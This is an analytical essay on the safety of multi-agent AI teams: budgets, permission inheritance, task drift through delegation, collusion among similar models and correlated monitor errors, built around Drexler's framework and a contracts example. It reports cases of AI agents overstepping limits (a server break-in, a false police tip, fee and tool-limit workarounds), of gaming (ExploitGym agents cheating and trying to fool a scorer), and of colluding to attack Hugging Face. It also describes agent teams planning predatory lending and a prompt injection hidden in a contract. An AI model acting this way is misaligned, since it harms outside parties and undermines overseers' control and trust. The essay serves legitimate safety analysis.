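A team of agents can also act unethically while completing its task. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared single agents with teams on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks. In each task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. On all twelve, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics.

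In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. A team of agents based on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them loans with automatic refinancing, and planning how to minimise attention from regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

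The division of work explains part of the difference. In the software tasks, agents solved their pieces separately, and none tracked the ethical goal for the whole system. In the consulting tasks, some agents ignored emails from colleagues who had raised ethical concerns, or left them out of later conversations. Shen and colleagues conclude that safety results for single agents "do not certify multi-agent deployments".

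The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. It was much smaller in all the consulting tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. Flat and hierarchical teams gave similar results, and the main structural influence was the share of agents with prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. If this holds more widely, it would help with sampling, because testing one form of team would provide some evidence about others.

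Harmless instructions can also conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model, at first unaware of each other, each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. With every model tested, the copies soon took each other for saboteurs and retaliated, for example by disabling the others' accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down their work. A reviewer who read each instruction separately would have found nothing wrong. An orchestrator that carelessly gave its subagents overlapping jobs could create a similar conflict.

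Dividing information among agents can also cause errors. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were spread among them. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups based on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups based on the other models 17% to 36%.

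A successful test with a small team of agents can also be a poor guide to how a larger team will perform. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game and measured what share of their proposed code changes was merged into the shared program. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, that share fell steeply as the team grew.

Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve these problems. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that scale makes them worse. It reports that large models reach near-total agreement and hardly correct one another, while small models stay more independent. Some of Anthropic's results suggest the opposite. In the conflict over programming languages, 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.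 Newer models therefore coordinate better in some situations. But groups based on Mythos 5 still did worse than a single agent with all the facts, so it is still not safe to judge a group by its individual members.

### A thousand agents and a proof

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one of the largest published trials of a composed team. Anthropic asked 1,000 agents, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The agents had to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

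Anthropic had already published such a proof in September 2026. Dozens of agents wrote it in eleven days on a platform designed for mathematics. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. In Drexler's terms, they guided the work but hardly participated in it.

The November team worked without the platform or a researcher's direction. Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers, and told the lead to divide the problem. Anthropic also supplied a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from the first proof. The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the first project, and its proof was a seventh as long. The 47 results gave the team a head start, so the improvement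 cannot be attributed to the new arrangement alone.

Each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. In his 2019 report, Drexler proposed a similar arrangement in which AI systems watch the plans and actions of other AI systems and intervene if necessary.

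Anthropic examined each action just before it happened and each proof when an agent submitted it, but none of these controls required a person to approve how the lead divided the work. This approach works very well for mathematics because Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. A badly organised team could waste time but would find it very hard to get a false proof accepted. The goal was one line long, so people could also examine it closely.

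Contract reviews have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Checking each action separately would also miss some of the failures that Shen and colleagues found. Searching for customers by postcode and drafting a loan offer are ordinary steps, and the harm is visible only in the whole plan. A classifier that judges one command at a time is better suited to catching an agent that tries to delete files or break out of its sandbox.

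Martin calls the trial a toy experiment that suggests what such teams can do within carefully designed limits. It shows that a model can lead a very large team to a correct result, but gives little evidence of how often that will happen, since by the earlier formula a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. Team size also caused practical problems. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

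Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of the finished models, lists the proof among the results of testing before release. Anthropic had therefore tested at least the model's ability to lead a large team before selling it. Customers also need to know what kinds of team a model puts together when a task is ambiguous or when the profitable answer is harmful. A system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, can show this only if the developer tested the model as an orchestrator. Even then, the company with forty contracts would have to run its own tests, because it chose the tools and wrote the standing instructions that its orchestrator uses.

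## Bounds on task, resources and authority

An untested subagent can do little harm if it has a small task, a small budget and no way to act outside the run. Drexler's premise about bounds calls for such limits on every service. In run-time composition, the limits have to cover the subagents, anything they start, and the team as a whole, because many small subagents can add up to a very large run.

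These limits cover the task (what a subagent should achieve and what counts as finished), resources (the tokens, time and money it may use) and authority (what it may read, change or send).

Drexler gives two reasons to expect a service to stay within its limits. Optimisation under cost limits removes whatever the task doesn't need, and a component cannot pass on information it lacks. He had in mind systems that developers train for a particular job, whereas an orchestrator makes a subagent by giving instructions to an already trained model.

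### Cost pressure and general models

Drexler predicted that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path", and that abilities far from a system's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, would be "reliably absent".

The prediction fails for the small model that reads the contracts. The model can also plan a route, translate a poem and write code, and it keeps these abilities when the orchestrator assigns it five contracts to read. Nobody optimises the model for reading contracts, and when many jobs share one model, removing abilities for one job would take extra work.

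Pressure to save resources can still affect how a model uses its abilities. A contract reader that writes poems wastes tokens, and developers can train models to avoid such waste. Drexler allows that a system serving other systems might perform unknown tasks, but says these would not be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". That does not rule out unwanted actions that use few resources or that help with the task. Sending a confidential contract to an outsider takes very few tokens, and getting round a restriction may save some. Suppose the legal checker runs out of free database searches and finds a way to avoid the fee. If developers reward only correct answers and low token use, they may train the model to do this.

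Drexler's condition that developers must also penalise side effects would cover such a case. But penalising side effects requires someone to notice them and decide how bad they were, whereas a program can count tokens automatically.

Pressure to cut costs can also remove safeguards. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for how AI agents should hand work to one another. It warns that agents competing on price and speed may skip expensive safety checks, and calls for mandatory checks on tasks such as financial transactions. In the contracts job, the reconciler added a contract that the legal checker had wrongly passed. In a batch without such mistakes, the reconciler would only add to the cost, so a system optimised on such batches might learn to leave it out.

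A company could still use a general model to train a compact one that does little except read contracts. Drexler notes that extracting skills from a trained system can be easier than learning them from experience alone. Like other advance development, training the compact model would be worth the cost only if the company used it often enough. Cost pressure therefore gives little assurance that a newly created subagent will keep to its task.

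### What a subagent cannot pass on

The argument about information carries over better. Drexler points out that a component cannot transfer information it does not have, "regardless of how internal communications are encoded". Developers therefore don't need to understand everything that two opaque components send each other, provided they control what each one receives. The third contract reader cannot reveal a price from the seventh reader's contracts, even by hiding a message in its report, because it never received those contracts.

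However, Drexler requires the information to be absent from the system's inputs "in both training and use", and an orchestrator controls only the inputs in use. As an example of the limits of inference, he says that a system that knew physics but no language could not work out a Wikipedia article. A general language model has probably been trained on that article, along with a great deal of material on law and computer security. Restricting its context protects only information that was not in the training data, such as the company's contracts and passwords.

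A subagent can also obtain information through its tools. The legal checker can search a database that the orchestrator has never consulted, and may learn things the orchestrator does not know. In O'Connor's system, where the model writes its own orchestration program, a child program does not inherit its parent's variables, but if it can read files, it may find information its parent left out. Limiting a subagent's context therefore restricts what it can learn only if its tools are also limited.

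The eight readers cannot access one another's contracts, but the orchestrator and the reconciler receive all eight reports. Dividing the documents therefore limits what each reader can disclose, but not what the orchestrator and reconciler can disclose.

### A limit per agent or a shared budget

Developers often limit the number of tokens that each agent may use. This works for a single agent, but it does little to limit a run in which agents can start other agents. Suppose that an orchestrator starts five subagents, each of these starts five more, and the process continues to a depth of three. The number of agents is

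1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156

If each of the 156 agents may use 100,000 tokens, the whole run may use 15.6 million. Adding another level of agents would raise the totals to 781 agents and 78.1 million tokens, without any agent exceeding its own limit.

A shared budget avoids this growth. The orchestrator receives a fixed number of tokens for the whole run, and any agent that starts others has to give them part of its own allowance:

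own use + sum of children's budgets ≤ own budget

Adding up this inequality for all the agents gives the limit for the run. Each child's budget appears once on the left, as tokens its parent gives away, and once on the right, as tokens the child may use, so the two cancel. What remains is

total use ≤ orchestrator's original budget

This holds for any number of agents and any depth.

The two kinds of limit also create different incentives. Under a limit per agent, every new subagent brings another 100,000 tokens, so an orchestrator that needs more has a reason to delegate. Under a shared budget, a subagent's tokens come out of the orchestrator's own allowance. Suppose the orchestrator has a million tokens, and every agent with children keeps a sixth of its budget and divides the rest equally among its five children. The 125 agents at the bottom, three levels down, would then have about 4,600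 tokens each, which may not be enough to read a long contract. The orchestrator would do better to create fewer subagents.

Tomašev and colleagues expect subagents to overrun their budgets or ask for more quite often, because precise estimates are difficult in complex environments. The third reader, for example, needed extra tokens for amendments that the orchestrator had not known about. An orchestrator can keep a reserve for such cases and reclaim what other subagents don't use, without raising the total budget. Alternatively, all the agents can draw on a common pool, with a cap for each agent so that one stuck in a loop cannot drain it.

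Each kind of resource needs its own limit. A one-hour deadline does not prevent 156 agents from working at once and using up to 156 hours of agent time. A token budget does not cover money a subagent spends through a purchasing tool.

### How a task grows as agents delegate it

A program can divide a budget by arithmetic, but an agent that delegates a task has to describe it in words, and a limit may disappear in the new description. Suppose that the contracts system allowed subagents to delegate in turn. The lawyer's request might change as follows:

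| Who gives the instruction | Instruction | Limit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | List which of these forty contracts break the payment rule, and name the clause to change | None |
| Orchestrator | Make sure that our supplier contracts comply with the payment rule | The forty contracts, and a list as the only result |
| Subagent | Correct any payment terms that break the rule | The lawyer's decision on whether to change a contract |
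| That subagent's subagent | Get suppliers to accept legal payment terms, and keep the terms up to date | A definite end |

Each instruction is a plausible reading of the one above it, but a subagent following the last one would negotiate with suppliers indefinitely. This can happen even if none of the agents has a goal of its own.

Tomašev and colleagues explain that such changes can go unchallenged because agents have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that they carry out without thinking critically about them. In their account, safety training and system instructions set this range for current AI systems, which comply unless a request triggers a hard violation. Subtle misunderstandings can therefore pass from agent to agent as delegation chains grow longer. An instruction to get suppliers to accept legal payment terms sounds harmless, so a subagent has no obvious reason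 to refuse it.

The risk grows with the number of delegations. A run with 156 agents has 155 of them. If each has an independent 1% chance of losing an important limit, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁵ ≈ 79%

The 1% figure is invented, and real errors may not be independent. An error's effect also depends on where it happens. An overly broad instruction to one of the orchestrator's first five subagents can affect 31 agents (that subagent and the 30 below it), while the same error at the bottom level affects only one.

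One precaution is to give every subagent the lawyer's original request, so that it can compare its instruction with what the lawyer wanted. But this conflicts with limiting information, since the request itself might be confidential if the job concerned a secret merger. A compromise is to pass down a short list of limits, such as "read only these files" and "contact nobody". The scaffold can copy the list into every subagent's context, so no agent has to restate it, though a subagent may still misread or ignore it.

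Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely, and otherwise divide the task further. This rule favours narrow instructions. If a reader has to quote the clause that sets the payment period, a program can check whether the quotation appears in the contract, but not whether the reader chose the right clause. The instruction "Make sure that our contracts comply" would fail the test. But division does not make every question verifiable, and whether a penalty is reasonable may remain a matter of judgement however finely the agents divide the question.

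They also suggest points in a delegation chain where an agent must either accept liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. Their framework is partly meant for markets where agents act for different owners. In a contracts run within one company, the company would be liable anyway, so only the requirement to stop and ask would matter.

Monitoring may reveal that a task has already expanded. Drexler suggests watching which services a system uses, even if nobody can interpret its internal workings. In his example, a system that organises food production can be expected to use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request for help synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning. A contract reader that looked up suppliers' phone numbers would be similarly suspicious. However, a new subagent has no history to show what is normal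 for it. If the monitor relies on the subagent's instruction instead, it may approve activity that fits the instruction but exceeds the lawyer's request.

### Inherited authority

When one computer program starts another, the new program often receives the same permissions. This is convenient, but it would give each contract reader everything the orchestrator can use. A safer rule is that a subagent may hold only permissions that its parent also holds:

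permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent)

If the scaffold applies this rule at every level, no subagent can have more authority than the orchestrator, however long the chain. Without the rule, an orchestrator that cannot send email could create a subagent that can.

Tomašev and colleagues go further and say that each subagent should receive only the permissions its task requires, so that an attacker who takes over one subagent does not gain control of the whole system. A subagent that reads contracts, for example, could read its five files but not change them. They also propose separate rules on which permissions an agent may give to others, because an agent that can use a tool properly may be a poor judge of which other agents to trust with it. An outside verifier could approve such transfers.

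In the confused deputy problem, an attacker tricks a program into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's purposes. Suppose a supplier hides a sentence in a contract telling any AI that reads it to email the company's price list to the supplier. A subagent with access to both the price list and email could obey. A subagent without email might still repeat the sentence in its report, and an orchestrator with access to both might act on it. The price list would then leak even though every subagent had stayed within its permissions. Giving file access and email to different subagents therefore protects the files only if their contents cannot travel from one subagent to the other, including through unplanned channels.

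Other organisations may also need to know whose authority an agent is using. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that a human owner issues to one named agent. It lists the agent's permissions and the period in which they apply, after which the credential expires. The owner can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds other possible restrictions, such as limiting the agent to a certain region, requiring several people to approve, and capping the length of the chain of delegation.

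In the contracts job, the lawyer could authorise the orchestrator to read the contracts folder until six o'clock and to pass this permission down one level. The orchestrator could then create readers with access to the folder, but the readers could not pass their access on to other subagents. This rule would not limit the number of readers, so the orchestrator could still create a thousand of them unless a budget prevented it.

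A credential can prove that the lawyer gave an agent access to a file, but not that the agent is using the file for the lawyer's purpose. The right amount of freedom therefore depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. Tomašev and colleagues would allow standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, they would give an agent access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. By this standard, a subagent might have standing permission to draft an email to a supplier but need the lawyer's approval to send it.

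### When Claude went beyond its limits

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives evidence that Anthropic's models sometimes exceed the intended scope of a task. It describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around limits in the model's own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

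Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted invented information about an unsolved homicide through a police form. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions prohibited creating accounts, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. The task was so broad that it was hard to list in advance everything the model should avoid.

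Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a flaw in the code on a university's server and used the flaw to run commands there. This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that off-task abilities will be absent, since a model doing scientific analysis had the skills to break into a server. Pressure to save tokens might not have prevented the break-in either, because the break-in served the analysis.

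Neither Anthropic's four categories nor Bot Mutiny's account of the cases mentions subagents, so it is unclear whether any were involved. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that each involved a single Claude instance, which kept trying to solve its assigned exercise throughout. These reports are therefore evidence of how far models respect limits, but they provide little evidence of how those limits change when a model delegates work.

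The one figure on subagents comes from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview. It lists "subagent permission escalation" at less than 0.01% in the company's offline monitoring. If that is a share of the model's completions, as it is for another item in the list, a million completions could include up to a hundred cases. The figure excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

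### Limits that the scaffold enforces

A defender of Drexler's premise can reply that the most important limits need not depend on a model's abilities or intentions. If the scaffold gives a reader no way to send email, the reader cannot send any, whether it has misunderstood its instruction, been tricked or formed a plan of its own. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of using an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Enforced limits can reduce the damage even when nobody knows the likelihood.

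Anthropic's response to the October cases relied heavily on such limits. Bot Mutiny reports that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its monitoring. The company also began moving internal agents to infrastructure with stronger containment, and acknowledged that alignment training alone was not yet enough.

Resource limits are the easiest to enforce. A scaffold can count tokens, agents and seconds without evaluating the work, and block the next call when the budget runs out. This works only if every call passes through the scaffold. A subagent that can run code and reach the internet might call an outside model through an account the scaffold does not monitor, so enforcing a resource limit also requires limiting the subagent's authority.

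A scaffold can enforce many limits on authority too. It can compare a subagent's permissions with its parent's and refuse any that the parent lacks. This is possible even in O'Connor's system, where the user still controls permissions. But the scaffold cannot easily tell which of the parent's permissions a subagent needs. An engineer can decide this in advance for familiar jobs, but the orchestrator usually has to decide for a new kind of subagent.

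Permissions may also allow more than their designers intended, as when Claude used URL shorteners to get around the limits in its web tool. Some of the relevant controls belong to other organisations. *Bot Mutiny* describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying. A rule that subagents receive no more permissions than their parent would not prevent this, because the token came from outside the system. If the agency had accepted only credentials tied to a named agent, like those in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, the token should have been useless to Claude.

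A scaffold cannot directly enforce the limits of a task, because an ordinary program cannot reliably judge whether "make sure that our contracts comply" goes beyond what the lawyer asked. Another model could judge this, but it would make mistakes too. The scaffold can restrict the files, tools, time and form of output. In the original contracts job, these restrictions work almost as well as a limit on the task itself. If the subagents can only read forty contracts and return text, the worst they can produce is a bad report, even if they are told to renegotiate every contract.

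The restrictions help much less when the job requires broad authority, as in the version where the system has to keep the company compliant from now on. Permission to send email then allows damaging messages as well as useful ones. The scaffold can limit the number of messages and the list of recipients, but it cannot check whether the lawyer would want a proposed contract change. For that, the company has to rely on sampling tests of the orchestrator or have the lawyer read each message before the system sends it.

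## Similar components, collusion and unintended agency

When a program cannot verify that a subagent has kept to its task, and the lawyer has no time to read everything, other models have to check the work. The contracts job already has two checkers, the legal checker and the reconciler. Following Drexler's premise about diversity, the checkers should differ from the systems they check and from one another, so that they don't collude or make the same mistakes.

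### Conditions for collusion

Collusion here means that several AI systems cooperate to deceive the people they work for. In the contracts job, the readers might skim their contracts, and the checker and reconciler might vouch for the reports anyway. Drexler lists five conditions that make collusion easier and five opposite conditions that disrupt it. The contracts job can score well or badly on them, as two versions of the team show:

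- In the single-model team, every subagent is a copy of the orchestrator's model, and the orchestrator writes every instruction.
- In the mixed team, the readers, the legal checker and the reconciler run on models from three companies. The scaffold also starts two critics on models from two more companies. An engineer wrote the critics' instructions in advance. The critics get the lawyer's request and the contracts from the scaffold, and they report directly to the lawyer.

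| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Single-model team | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Helps | Partly disrupts |
| Collusion survives some defectors | One defector can expose it | Helps | Disrupts |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Helps | Partly disrupts |
| Repeated decisions that all can see | Single decisions, mostly unseen | Mostly disrupts | Disrupts |
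| All know that these conditions hold | Much of this shared knowledge is missing | Helps | Disrupts |

The single-model team has eleven members, but only the four that handle a given contract (one reader, the legal checker, the reconciler and the orchestrator) would have to collude over it. An honest member would also find it hard to expose the others. If the reconciler noticed that a reader had skimmed a contract, it would tell the orchestrator, whereas a critic in the mixed team would tell the lawyer. The orchestrator writes the final answer and could leave the objection out.

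Run-time composition meets one of Drexler's conditions with almost no extra effort, because subagents that start without memories, do one task and stop have little chance to build up cooperation over many rounds, whichever models they run on.

Most of the mixed team's advantage comes from the critics' separate instructions and their direct communication with the lawyer. The variety of models contributes less, so a company with access to only one model could still get much of the benefit.

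Drexler also argues that a fixed function cannot negotiate with another system or adapt to its purpose. This holds for a translator that receives one passage at a time. A language model with frozen weights is also a fixed function of its input, but that input may include messages from another subagent, and its response can depend on them. Two frozen models can therefore negotiate if they can exchange enough text.

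AI services may be able to collude without exchanging text. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. The paper also describes it as an advantage that digital agents can be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. For the same reason, copies may be bad at monitoring one another.

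In a later online exchange, Drexler stresses that his argument about collusion depends on how the systems are arranged and does not assume any limit on their intelligence. Training an orchestrator to produce good answers with few resources gives it little incentive to create critics that can report problems without going through it, so the scaffold has to supply them.

### The cost of shared mistakes

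Similar components can cause trouble even if all of them are honest. Suppose that three critics check the final list of contracts, and that each misses 20% of the errors in it. If they miss errors independently, the share that all three miss is

0.2³ = 0.8%

If the critics are identical, they all miss the same 20%, and the second and third add nothing. Real critics fall somewhere in between. Suppose that they behave identically on a share *s* of the errors and independently on the rest. Then

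share missed by all three = *s* × 0.2 + (1 − *s*) × 0.2³

If the three critics behave identically half the time, they jointly miss 10.4%, which is thirteen times as much as independent critics would miss. Adding more critics of the same kind hardly helps, because the first term does not depend on how many there are, and even a hundred would miss 10%. Making the three critics less alike helps more. With *s* at a quarter, they would miss 5.6%.

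In this simple model, *s* is also the correlation between any two critics' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Researchers have measured this correlation for real AI models.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better in 400 cases with known answers. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the three critics of the final list were this similar, about 11.6% of the errors would get past all three, so the invented figure of one half is realistic.

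Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The difficulty of the cases, at least as measured by how smaller models did on them, did not explain much of the correlation either.

Models of different strength shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of only about 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and the three leading models still had the most accurate majority vote, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed group. The mixed group did best on a second set of cases that were harder for the leading models.

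These results concern voting, whereas a critic in the contracts job only has to raise an alarm. A weak critic with different blind spots may be more useful in that role than in a vote, because nobody has to accept its judgement, but the lawyer would have to deal with more false alarms.

The number of independent judges that a group is worth comes from a standard formula. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*, it is

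*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In the main test the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

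All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in that test. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Legal clauses are open to the same kind of disagreement.

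*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a much larger sample of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A legal checker that reads "thirty days" as compliant will likewise pass a reader's report that makes the same mistake.

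*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The evidence on copies of one model is less clear. Hossain and colleagues gave each of five small models two styles of prompt, and expected the two versions of a model to share more errors than different models did. They shared slightly fewer on one set of cases and considerably more on another. A company that uses several models therefore cannot assume that their errors will be more independent than those of copies given different instructions. It has to measure how often the models fail together on cases with known answers.

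The script was the most independent check in the contracts job. It caught the legal checker's mistake about "thirty days" because a script doesn't default to the usual reading of a familiar phrase. But the orchestrator wrote the script, so if the orchestrator had misunderstood the law, the script would have been wrong in the same way.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes to protect large networks of agents with four layers of defence: the rules of the market they work in, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The paper says the combined defence would be robust if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. That condition is hard to meet if similar models act as the agents, the monitors and the judges of whether an agent has done its job.

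### Isolated agents that found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI researchers launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

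People had launched these agents, and no orchestrator had composed them into a team. But one agent soon began assigning work to others, which passed parts of it on. While this agent was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this agent. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a "sprawling hierarchy". The incident is therefore weak evidence about teams that an orchestrator designs, but good evidence about what similar agents can do once they can communicate.

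Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search and classify it, and checked what they could by hand.

Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible by accident, and agents that noticed this looked for ways to cheat. According to Greenblatt's short summary of the investigation (2026), they had a cheat for every task within four hours. However, they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Much of what they did next was an attempt to fool this imagined scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about it.

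METR had its analysis agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The analysis agents labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail.

Two of Drexler's conditions should have disrupted this collusion. There were many actors, and any one could have exposed the others by alerting a person. Yet of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person or reporting the activity elsewhere, but found none that tried. Some saw no easy way to do so and did not look for one.

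The other three conditions favoured collusion. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and all had similar tasks. They worked together for days on a board that everyone could read, so they knew a great deal about one another's situation. A large number of actors disrupts collusion only if the actors differ, so if one model tends not to report its peers, a thousand copies of it may offer hardly more protection than one.

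The agents also cooperated despite having separate tasks. Some with little budget left ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the results. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, which might explain this. Objections occasionally worked. When one agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Another agent declined to join the attack, but these objections did not stop it.

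Drexler could reasonably say that the incident supports his list. His argument covers systems that only answer questions and whose inputs developers control, whereas these agents had powerful tools and received messages that nobody had approved. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents. Someone therefore has to test whether the members of a composed team really are isolated, as they would test any other safeguard.

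METR's account also has limits. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover, agreed on its questions, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It had no access to the main model involved, and a small part of the activity was missing from its records.

Another limit is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had also taken part in the incident. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious. METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the action. METR saw no sign that either had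 done this on purpose. The two reviewers were similar and had a similar blind spot, and the second did not correct the first. The attack is not in doubt, but the account of the agents' motives depends heavily on such reviewers.

### When a team is itself an agent

Drexler warned in 2019 against assuming that any system of capable agents must itself be one large agent. It is easy to make that assumption about the agents on the message board, because they pursued a shared aim that nobody had given them.

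The assumption draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it acts as if it maximises the expected value of a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. Many people in AI safety assumed that a group of such agents would also maximise some utility function and therefore behave like a single planner. Drexler replies that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents, and that a group need not maximise anything.

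An old example from voting theory shows how this can happen. Suppose that three subagents choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote:

| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| Three | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility function *u* for the whole team would need

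*u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A)

which is impossible. Each subagent is perfectly consistent, but the team is not.

Drexler also replies that a client who deals with several agents can ask one for a plan and its competitor to criticize the plan. Treating the group as a single agent assumes that the client cannot do this, so he considers the two structurally different.

Both replies are correct, but neither applies well to a team under one orchestrator. The contracts orchestrator ranks the plans without holding a vote, and the readers' instructions give them no stake in its choice, so their preferences cannot form a cycle. The lawyer cannot ask a reader for a second opinion, because only the orchestrator communicates with the lawyer. Drexler's replies apply much better to the mixed team, whose critics have an opposing task and report directly to the lawyer.

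The short lives of the subagents don't change this. Drexler points out that a computer system need not build up changes over time or pursue anything beyond its immediate task, and each reader fits that description. But the orchestrator keeps the goal in its own context as readers come and go, much as a company can pursue a project for years with temporary staff. A goal can even outlast the agent that coordinates the work. When the agent that had started the ExploitGym message board was running low on budget, it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then became the main coordinator.

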